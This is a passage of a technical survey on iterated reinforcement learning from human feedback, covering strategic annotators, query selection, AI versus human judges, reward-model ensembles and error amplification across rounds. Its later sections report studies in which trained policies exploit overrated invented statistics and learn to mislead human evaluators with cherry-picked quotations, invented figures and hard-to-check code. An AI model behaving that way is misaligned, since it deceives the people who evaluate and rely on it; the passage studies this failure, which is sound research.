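When labels work like votes, annotators can gain by voting tactically. In the first example, A's supporters lose although they are the majority, but they can make A win without lying about A. If more than 35% of all annotators, or about two thirds of A's supporters, claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops below 0.55 and A wins. Checks for careless work would miss these false labels, because the annotators would give them consistently and agree with one another.

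Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that, as a consequence of the Borda result, annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this problem for methods that fit a separate linear reward to each annotator. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a policy they like better by misreporting. Neither max-min training nor maximising the average reward is strategyproof.

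One of their examples needs only two annotators. The first cares only about accuracy and the second only about friendliness (the labels are added here). Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both annotators report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like accuracy, this cancels the second annotator's weight and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first annotator's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

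Preventing this entirely greatly limits the reward a method can guarantee. They proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k annotators can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best attainable average reward, or 1% with 100 annotators. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

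Their own method has a more modest goal. It fits a reward to each annotator's labels and takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature. It then trains the policy on the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. The median limits manipulation. If three annotators give friendliness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third can claim a weight of 5 and raise the average from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. The third annotator can move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.5, which pushes the policy away from what they want.

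With k annotators, n labels from each and d features, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The policy's shortfall from the best average reward is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the possible policies. Making these bounds small for language models takes a great deal of data. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 as the number of features in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 would take about 400,000 labels from each annotator. Real performance could be much better than the bound, but the proof covers only linear rewards and assumes that policies can adjust each feature independently.

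The median also discards information about how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, four fifths of annotators give the grant information a weight of −1 and one fifth give it +20, so the median is −1 and the information is left out. The method's guarantee depends on the median being close to the average, which it isn't in cases like this. A rule that reflected the low-income students' strong preference would have to respond to strong claims, and then anyone could gain by exaggerating.

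Whether this is worth guarding against depends on who the annotators are. Contractors who compare summaries for an hourly wage have little reason to care which policy the training produces. Users who rate a chatbot's answers on immigration or abortion may care a great deal, and a campaign could organise them. A developer who collects labels from the public could reduce the risk by assigning comparisons at random, so that volunteers can't pick the ones they want to influence, and by limiting how many labels each person contributes.

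## Deciding what to ask and what to keep in the next round

At the end of a round, a developer has a trained policy, a store of old comparisons and some money for new ones. The developer has to choose which outputs to have judged, whether people or a language model will judge them, and how much of the old data and the old policy to carry over.

### Asking where reward models disagree

One way to reduce labeling is to skip questions whose answers the reward model can already predict. A single reward model can't reliably identify those questions, because it can be confident and wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They drew many more pairs of clips than annotators could judge, had every model predict the annotator's choice, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

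Suppose five reward models predict that an annotator will prefer the first clip with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. The standard deviation is 39 percentage points, so this pair goes to an annotator, whose answer will contradict either two or three of the models. If all five predict 50%, the standard deviation is zero and the pair is not sent. The annotator's choice is uncertain, but all five models already predict a close call, so one more label would improve them little.

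The method has a poor record in practice. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to random choice.

Choosing pairs by how much the models disagree could have gone wrong in several ways. The chosen pairs may be redundant. If the models mainly disagree about bulleted lists, most of a batch of 500 pairs could be about bulleted lists, even though the first 50 labels would have been enough to resolve the disagreement. Models may also disagree because there is nothing to learn. When annotators score greetings more or less at random, models fitted to different resamples find different accidental patterns in those scores, so the selection rule picks more greetings. And some disagreements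 don't matter, such as which of two terrible responses is worse, because the policy will never give either. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, but left this to later work.

Choosing which questions to ask worked well for Chen and colleagues, but they were ranking a fixed set of reading passages. A policy in training keeps producing new outputs, and its labels usually arrive in batches.

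The selected pairs are unusual, so agreement rates measured on them don't apply to the policy's ordinary outputs. Where annotators want different things, the choice of pairs can also change which response gets the highest reward, as it did with responses A, B and C. It therefore seems wise to include some randomly chosen pairs in every round. Five hundred would be enough to measure agreement to within about 4 percentage points. They could also be used to test the selection method, by refitting the reward model once with the 500 random pairs and once with 500 selected ones and comparing how well the two versions predict fresh labels.

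### Generating more useful pairs

A developer can change how the policy generates pairs instead of picking from a pool of finished ones. Developers usually draw both responses from the current policy. *PILAF* (2025) proposes drawing some pairs from two altered versions of it, with one response from each. One version is pushed further away from the starting model and the other is pulled back towards it. An annotator who compares the two responses is in effect judging whether the policy should keep moving in its current direction.

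The experiments used DPO and collected new labels either after each pass through the training data or after every training step. The method's policies had higher rewards and diverged less from the starting model than those trained with the alternatives. When labels were collected after each pass, the method cut the cost of labelling and computing by more than 40%.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided all the labels and was also used to measure the final reward. This is a reasonable way to compare sampling methods without the expense of human labels, but it leaves out the trouble people have choosing between two nearly identical responses. It is not known whether people would find these pairs easier or harder to judge than ordinary ones.

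### Looking for situations where the reward fails

A reward model may also do well on every kind of prompt in the batch and fail on a kind that nobody included. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tackle this for rewards that an engineer writes by hand. Engineers normally write a reward, discover a situation in which it causes bad behaviour, revise it and carry on, sometimes after the robot is already in use. The method brings those situations forward:

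1. The engineer writes a reward that works in the test situations seen so far.
2. A program works out which true rewards could have led a competent engineer to write it. There are usually many. A road without obstacles, for example, provides no evidence of how strongly to penalise hitting one.
3. For a sample of new situations, the program estimates how far the engineer's next revision would narrow down the possibilities, and proposes the situation that would narrow them most.
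4. The engineer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, using a reward with six features, such as progress and distance from other vehicles. With simulated engineers, the proposals led to better driving in new situations than either random proposals or a rule that always proposed the most crowded roads. One of the most useful proposals was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

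Fourteen robotics experts then tried the method, and their rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, across seven checks. Some of the failures the method exposed, including near misses, violated none of these checks, so a search for violations would have missed them. The study was small, and all the experts came from the researchers' own university. The method also needs a simulator or a large supply of realistic situations.

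The idea could also apply to language models. A developer could take several reward models that fit the labels about equally well, score 64 responses to a prompt with each, and look for prompts where the models' top-scoring responses differ and each model gives the others' top responses low scores. This still selects prompts by disagreement, but it focuses on the responses that optimisation would favour, where errors do the most damage. He and Dragan tested only the driving task, so the benefit for language models is a guess.

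In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot also chooses the form of the question. The robot is learning to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It sorts situations into groups and asks more often about groups in which recent answers contradicted what it had learned. It then picks a format, such as asking the person to approve an action, correct it, or choose the safer of two actions. The choice depends on how likely the person is to answer in that format, how much effort answering takes, and how much error remained after earlier answers in that format. Formats that the robot has rarely tried get a bonus.

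In four simulated tasks, this approach did as well as or better than the alternatives. Among single formats, corrections worked best when few questions were asked. Choosing the safer of two actions, the format closest to an ordinary comparison, was less effective alone but did better when combined with corrections. This gives some reason to occasionally ask annotators of language models to edit a response instead of making another comparison, although an edit takes much longer.

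The simulated people always answered correctly and immediately, and Anand and Saisubramanian have not yet run a study with users. Avoiding side effects also raised the robot's cost of reaching its goal. On one task, where some damage was unavoidable, that cost averaged 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties. The robot that learned from feedback had apparently become more careful than necessary.

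### People or a language model as the judge

Vendors deliver human labels on a schedule that fits badly with training. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers labels every week for six weeks. Buyers spend the first weeks mostly adjusting the instructions, and they discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, the vendor keeps delivering labels on outputs from a model that the buyer no longer trusts. Postponing is difficult because vendors book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

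Using a language model to label the data avoids these delays. Lambert reports that many new projects skip human labels for this kind of reason and use AI labels or an existing reward model instead. For some tasks, developers don't need a judge. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the same letter, they can generate one poem with that instruction and another without it, and record the first as better. In mathematics, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

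Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not publicly known, though professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular ones. Some human effort has moved from judging responses to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. The largest recent releases of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

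A developer can use different kinds of judge for different pairs in the same batch. For example, 70% of the pairs might be easy and 30% hard. An AI judge might be right on 95% of the easy pairs but only 45% of the hard ones, because it makes some of the same mistakes as the policy. People might be right on 90% of the easy pairs and 75% of the hard ones.

| Who judges | Share of correct labels | Share of pairs that people judge |
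| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judge only | 80% | 0% |
| People only | 86% | 100% |
| People on a random 30%, AI on the rest | 82% | 30% |
| People on the hard 30%, AI on the rest | 89% | 30% |

A batch that mixes human and AI labels can be better than an all-human one with less than a third of the human labour, but nearly all the gain depends on knowing which pairs are hard. In 2024, Miranda and others trained a program on MultiPref to predict which mixture would produce the best reward model. Reward models trained on the mixtures it chose beat those trained on either source alone by 7–13% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

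The AI judge's confidence is a less reliable way to find hard pairs, because the judge can be very confident when it makes systematic errors. Repeating the question won't expose those errors either. It is better to have people judge a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs in every round. A sample of 400 pairs would give the rate of agreement between human and AI labels to within about 5 percentage points. If agreement falls from one round to the next, the policy may be learning to produce whatever the AI judge overrates, and people should label more of the pairs. A fall could also mean that the responses in each pair have become closer in quality, so it helps to measure how often people agree with one another on the same sample.

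The choice of human judge may matter. Lambert mentions an unresolved question about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses to it, since they may reward the one that flatters them. Having someone else compare the responses avoids this but makes long conversations hard to arrange, because each turn would have to wait for the second person.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

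Many teams have reported gains from repeated rounds without testing which parts of the procedure produced them. The best evidence on what to keep comes from the controlled four-round experiment mentioned earlier. In each round, the policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating this sort of training, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the answers. The researchers fitted much smaller reward models to these comparisons, with 70 million parameters in the main runs and 160 million in others, and trained the policy against them for up to 6,000 steps. During training, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

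The labels apparently contained no noise, since the gold model supplied them and the detailed list of settings includes no flip rate. So the experiment tests whether repetition fixes errors that come from having too few labels in the wrong places, but not what happens when annotators make mistakes.

In the basic version, the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and the policy restarted from its original state each round. The first round showed ordinary overoptimisation, with the gold score collapsing below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold ones. Most of the improvement came early, and it levelled off after three rounds.

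The researchers also put the learned and gold scores on the same scale and measured the distance between their distributions, since an average can hide errors on the few responses that the reward model rates highest. Training first brought the distributions closer together, but they moved apart again once the policy had diverged far from its starting point. This happened in all four rounds, and fastest in the first. Even after four rounds, the reward model was reliable only within a certain distance of the starting policy.

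### Keeping old comparisons

The experiment compared three ways of choosing the data for the next reward model.

| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything so far | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| A sample drawn equally from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest alone |
| The newest round only | 1,000 | Worst of the three, but far better than the first round |

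The last row helps to separate the effect of fresh labels from that of more labels, which the two rounds in the simulated playhouse could not do. The newest-only reward model in round four learned from as many comparisons as the reward model in round one, and the policy restarted from the same point both times. The policy collapsed at high divergence in round one but not in round four, so the source of the labels must matter.

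Fresh labels may not be better value for money, because by round four the developer has paid for 4,000 labels and discarded 3,000. A fair test would compare the four rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, but the researchers don't report one.

The other rows separate the effect of mixing labels from different rounds from the effect of having more labels. Drawing 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds instead of one helped a little, and using all 4,000 helped more. This is expected with so few labels, because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance, and pooling took this experiment past that number. A developer who collects 50,000 labels per round might gain much less from keeping the old ones.

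Random noise should make pooling labels across rounds more valuable. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, each label on a close pair carries only a quarter as much information, so 4,000 noisy comparisons are worth about 1,000 clean ones. Systematic errors make pooling less valuable, because the old mistakes stay in every later fit. If the developer rewrote the instructions after round one because annotators had misunderstood them, the round-one labels are answers to a different question. Storing the instruction version with each label lets the developer drop or relabel only the affected ones.

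Pooling also requires more computation with every round. The researchers tried to improve the smaller sample by including every instruction exactly once, but this helped only slightly. They concluded that no low-computation method could replace training on all the data.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A compromise is to keep the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble what the policy does now. Importance weighting divides each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced it, then multiplies the two responses' ratios to get the weight of the comparison. In 2025, Ackermann and others used such weights to correct a reward model as the policy moved away from the model's training data, without collecting new labels, and reported better policies for summarising and chat.

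The problem is that a few comparisons soon get nearly all the weight. Suppose the old policy gave concise answers 90% of the time and padded ones 10%, and the current policy gives each 50% of the time. The ratio of current to old probability is 0.56 for a concise answer and 5 for a padded one.

| Old comparison | Share of the old batch | Weight | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two concise answers | 81% | 0.31 | 25% |
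| One of each | 18% | 2.8 | 50% |
| Two padded answers | 1% | 25 | 25% |

After the policy has moved just 0.5 nats, 1% of the old comparisons carry a quarter of the total weight, and 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 1,300. This is the usual measure, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, the useful fraction of the data at a divergence of K nats is exp(−4K), which is less than 2% at one nat. At the divergences in the four-round experiment, almost none of the data would remain useful. Developers can cap the weights, which keeps more of the data but corrects less.

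Importance weighting also can't show whether people like a kind of response that the old batch didn't contain, such as padded answers. It changes the fit only when the reward model has to trade accuracy on one kind of response for accuracy on another. Given enough labels, a model that can fit the annotators' preferences everywhere should reach the same rewards without weights. Weighting therefore seems most useful late in a round, when the policy has changed a little and the next labels have not arrived.

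### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also keep the old reward models and combine their scores. The case for doing so comes mainly from single-round work. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores for each response in three ways. The first was the average, the second was the lowest score, and the third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

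average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose all five models give response X a score of 2, so X gets 2 by every method. Response Y gets 8 from one model and 1 from the other four. Its average is 2.4, so training a policy on the average favours Y and exploits the one model that overrates it. The lowest score for Y is 1, and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is −1.5, so both cautious methods rank X higher.

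In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, while the plain average still overoptimised with noisy labels. The ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In PPO training, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). Preventing it with the penalty alone took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. Ensembles of four reward models worked about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

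Coste and colleagues chose the 25% error rate because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of pairs. But two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 25% of pairs agree on only 62.5% of all pairs. This is near the bottom of the 60–75% agreement range that Coste and colleagues cite, so the noisy test was rather severe.

An ensemble only protects against errors that its members don't share. If the labels favor longer answers, reward models trained on them will all learn to do the same, and a penalty for disagreement won't apply because the models agree. Fresh labels can correct a shared error. In principle, ensembles and repeated rounds of feedback should therefore complement each other. Coste and colleagues asked whether the gains from ensembles would hold when developers keep updating the reward model.

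In the four-round experiment, the ensembles combined reward models from successive rounds, so their members had learned from different data. Averaging their scores was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. One likely reason is that the average includes errors that later models have corrected. If the first-round model overrates padded answers by 4 points and the three later models score them correctly, the average still overrates them by 1 point.

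Weight averaging did about as well as the ensemble. It averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them, whereas an ensemble of four has to score every response four times. Because the two methods differ so little in quality, the researchers suggest choosing between them by how much compute each needs.

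When the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, ensembles and using the lowest score improved the most, and by the fourth round both performed nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons. Reward models in commercial use are far larger, so the advantage of pooling over combining models may not hold for them. Nobody seems to have tested the most natural combination, which is to refit several reward models on the pooled data in every round and train on a cautious score.

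### Restarting the policy or continuing

The last decision is which policy to start each round from. Restarting from the original model gave the best results of the options tried, while continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst. The continued policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though its reward model kept receiving fresh labels. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy gives much the same answer every time, so it rarely produces the better answers that a corrected reward would favour.

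They also tried starting each round from a policy whose parameters lay between the original model's and the latest policy's. Performance improved steadily each round, and improved more with the larger reward model. After four rounds, though, this method still performed worse than restarting, and it did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely.

These results appear to contradict the early work on games, in which one policy trained from start to finish and new labels corrected the exploits it found. The length of the rounds probably explains the difference. Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model between 500 short iterations, so the policy had little time to exploit its errors before the next update. Here the reward stayed fixed for thousands of steps at a time. Continuing to train the same policy may be safe if the developer stops each round before the gold score, or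 a human win rate, begins to fall.

Restarting also limits how far the policy can improve, because each policy gets only one round of training. Repeating that training was easy for the small models in this experiment, since all four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor. A company training a large model would find it much harder to discard the last policy and train again.

These choices matter more the further training moves the policy from its starting point. Different ways of combining reward models gave similar results below about 50 nats, and the collapse came only after about 200. Ziegler and colleagues' style policies moved 6 to 10 nats. These figures are not strictly comparable because researchers estimate divergence in different ways, but a developer who trains lightly in each round can probably use the options that take fewer resources.

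### The options side by side

| Option | What speaks for it | Cost | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about random pairs | As good as selection by disagreement in Atari games | Rare problems seldom come up | Users report faults that never appear in the batch |
| Ask where reward models disagree | Skips questions with predictable answers | Several models to fit, slower updates | No gain over the same number of random pairs |
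| Search for situations where the reward fails | Found failures that fixed checks missed | A simulator or a large pool of prompts | Proposals keep repeating the same situation |
| Use an AI judge, with people on hard pairs | Fast, and possibly more accurate than either alone | Regular human checks | Human and AI labels agree less each round |
| Train on all comparisons | Best result over four rounds | Longer refitting, old mistakes stay in | Dropping an old batch improves predictions of new labels |
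| Train on the newest comparisons | Cheap, and follows changed instructions | Discards labels already paid for | An error from an earlier round returns |
| Use a cautious ensemble | Reduced overoptimisation, even with noisy labels | Every response needs several scores | The models agree while people's ratings fall |
| Restart the policy | Most robust over four rounds | Full training in every round | Each round ends at about the same quality |
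| Continue the policy | Builds on earlier training | Bad habits carry over | Responses to a prompt become nearly identical |

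## When repeated rounds make an error worse

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation shrank over four rounds of fresh labels. Their simulated annotator never made a mistake, so it correctly labelled any exploit that appeared in a new batch. People sometimes miss an exploit, and when they do, the next round gives the reward model more evidence for the same error.

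### How a fault spreads between rounds

Suppose 5% of a policy's responses contain an invented statistic, and the reward model overrates invented statistics so much that any response with one outscores any response without. The developer draws 16 responses to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest score. The probability that none of the 16 contains an invented statistic is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. In the other 56% of cases, the developer selects a response that contains one. If the policy imitates these selections perfectly, the share of its responses with an invented statistic rises from 5% to 56%.

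The developer then draws pairs of responses for the next batch of comparisons.

| Responses with an invented statistic | Share of pairs before training | Share of pairs after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 90.3% | 19.4% |
| One of the two | 9.5% | 49.3% |
| Both | 0.3% | 31.3% |

In 49% of pairs, only one response contains an invented statistic, five times as many pairs as before. These pairs are very informative about whether inventing a statistic is a fault, while the 31% in which both responses contain one give no information.

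The effect of the next round depends on whether the annotators check the statistics. If they check and choose the honest response 80% of the time, the refitted reward model will score invented statistics 1.39 lower, and the next round of training will remove them. If they find numbers convincing and choose the invented statistic 80% of the time, the reward model will score it 1.39 higher. Hundreds of labels will then support an error that may have started as an accident in a few dozen comparisons. Two annotators would agree on 68% of these pairs in either case, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell which happened. Random slips can't entrench an error like this as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

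Waiting also makes the fault harder to correct. Suppose the developer trains the same policy for a second round while the reward model still overrates invented statistics. Selecting the best of 16 would then raise the share of responses with invented statistics from 56% to more than 99.99%, and only about one new pair in 250,000 would include one response with the fault and one without. Even annotators who had since learned to spot the fault could rarely report it by comparing the policy's outputs with each other. They could still report it if the developer paired each new response with one from the original policy, because 95% of those pairs would differ in this way. This is another reason to mix in older outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did, or to restart the policy in each round.

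### A policy that shapes its own reward model

In this illustration, the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this influence as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best response. The policy is the leader because it generates the reward model's training data, and the reward model's best response is to fit that data.

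Ordinary training ignores this influence. At each update, it treats the reward model as fixed and raises the probability of whatever currently scores well. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what training would maximise if it also took the next refit into account:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the current score of response y to prompt x. I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the average score of the policy's responses. The steering term, the product of I(x, y) and g, is positive if training the reward model on y would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them.

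Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that looked ahead would avoid responses the reward model overrates, because retraining on those responses lowers their scores. Ordinary training doesn't look ahead, so it exploits overrated responses until retraining corrects their scores, and by then the policy may have moved on to another error. They call the resulting failure to reach a good policy "alignment collapse".

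Their proposed correction, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the steering term to the score:

correction = −(r − U) × s

U is the value that the labels give a response, and s measures how strongly training on a response changes its own score. Suppose response X has a score of 8 but U = 5, while response Y has a score of 6 but U = 7. With s = 1, the correction lowers X's score to 5 and raises Y's to 7, so the policy learns to prefer Y.

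A developer who knew U for every response wouldn't need a reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If X's score fell from 8 to 7 in that update, it was probably too high before and may still be too high.

Neither version helps when annotators share the error, because U comes from their labels. Suppose a response scores 6 and is worth 4, but annotators would value it at 8, so the correction is +2. Looking ahead would lead the policy towards responses that annotators will overrate, which is the manipulation the argument was supposed to rule out. The analysis avoids this case by assuming the labels reflect true utility.

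### Tests of the correction

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the correction on a policy that outputs ten numbers. True utility had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on only the latest 50 samples. The ordinary policy at first moved towards the peak but did not reach it in 4,000 rounds. The corrected policy, which had access to the true utility, came close.

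Two simpler changes each largely eliminated the collapse without any correction: widening the hidden layers to 256 units, and keeping all earlier samples. Keeping the latest 500 samples instead of 50 didn't reliably help. So in this setting, collapse mainly affects a reward model that is too small to represent what people want or that is trained without most of their earlier feedback. This fits the four-round experiment, where training on all comparisons worked best.

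The second test used a language model with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt. The program selected one, trained the policy to imitate it, and updated the reward model on a comparison between the selected response and a reference response. Ordinary training selected the response with the highest score, while the two corrected methods each added their correction to the scores before selecting. A larger language model then judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

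| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction using true labels against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true labels against estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is a generous estimate of what foresight can achieve, because calculating the correction required the simulated annotator to judge all eight responses at every step, while ordinary training had it judge only the selected one. A fairer comparison would be with a method that used the same eight judgements to pick the best response directly.

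The 54.6% figure is more relevant because developers don't have true labels for every candidate, but the evidence for it is weak. It narrowly passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.03) and would narrowly fail a two-sided one. The test also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Each method was trained only once, so another random seed could produce a different winner.

Another problem is that the simulated annotator was a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from. It scored each response by how predictable the text was under that model, so its labels favoured whatever the original model was likely to write. A correction based on these labels may improve truthfulness partly by keeping the policy close to the original model, and a stronger KL penalty might also do that. The reported comparisons leave out the original model, so they don't show whether this happened.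 They also don't show that ordinary training made the policy worse from round to round.

The reward model was also mostly frozen, and only its final layer learned from new comparisons. This reduces the computation the experiment needs, but it limits the reward model's ability to correct itself, and the small-network results suggest that such limits cause collapse. In commercial training, developers usually refit far more of the model. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the loop can fail even with accurate labels, but they don't show how often this happens with a large reward model that trains on all the data.

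### Wrong labels over several rounds

Unlike Gauthier and colleagues, Fu and Xue (2026) added mistakes to their labels. In *TPMM-DPO*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO on 12,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. After each round, the current policy wrote new responses to the training prompts, and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then flipped some of the labels at random. They varied both the flip rate and the number of rounds. In ordinary iterated DPO, each round starts from the previous round's policy and penalises movement away from it. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy to the original one.

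| Added flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Without added label flips, the policy improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it improved in the second round and got worse in the third. The drops were about 2 points, which is small for a test of 1,000 prompts, but other measures fell further at the 10% flip rate. For example, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%.

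Random label flips alone should only slow improvement, so the decline must have another cause. Probably, each round starts from the previous policy and keeps whatever that policy learned from individual wrong labels. The penalty then holds the new policy close to this flawed starting point. It also limits only how far the policy moves in each round, not how far it moves over all rounds. Wolf and colleagues' policies also did worst when they continued from the previous round, even without label noise.

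Fu and Xue instead penalise movement away from a merged policy, which averages the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights chosen to fit the preference labels. At a flip rate of 10%, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. Averaging with equal weights reached 63.7%. The unbiased loss by Chowdhury and others, which corrects for a known flip rate, reached 65.9%, so much of the benefit doesn't require merging policies. No method helped when half the labels were flipped.

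This is a small study of one model. The first batch had human labels, which may already have contained mistakes, while the gold model labelled the later batches, so part of the improvement in round two may come from the change of annotator.

Consistent mistakes can do more damage because a policy can learn to produce what they reward. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) tests this on mathematics problems by replacing 20% of the correct answers with 0. The model attempted each problem several times and trained on attempts that reached the recorded answer. It found a solution that matched a corrupted answer in 28.1% of cases with many attempts, but in only 4.3% with two. The arithmetic is the same as for the best of 16. If each attempt had a 2% chance of reaching the corrupted answer, the chance that at least one would reach it is about 4% with two attempts and 28% with 16.

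When the model made fewer attempts, it found too few correct solutions to learn from and stalled at 12.7% accuracy. Heavy sampling did better at first, but the paper reports that the policy eventually degraded. The paper's method repairs failed solutions and discards those whose reasoning can't be reconciled with the recorded answer, which kept the rate of matches to corrupted answers at 4.9%.

### Policies that convince the annotators

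A recorded answer of 0 stays equally wrong throughout training, but people can become less accurate as the policy changes, because it may learn to write answers that are harder to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with two language models of about 7 billion parameters.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The other model wrote programs. Its reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of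 their own.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, with bonuses for correct judgements. All the figures in the table describe these judgements.

| Training | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
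| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators weren't careless, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

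The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the earlier model's, and it supported wrong answers with cherry-picked quotations or invented figures that sounded authoritative. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so people tended to run tests instead of following the logic. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first.

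Wen and colleagues ran only one round of training, but their results suggest that a second could amplify errors. After the model was trained with the specific reward, people judged 58.5% of its answers wrongly, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A reward model fitted to those judgements would tend to learn the reverse of the truth. Corrections for a flip rate assume that fewer than half the labels are wrong, so they would make this worse. Collecting labels on the current policy's outputs is normally the strength of iterated reward learning, but here it would mean collecting them where people are least reliable.

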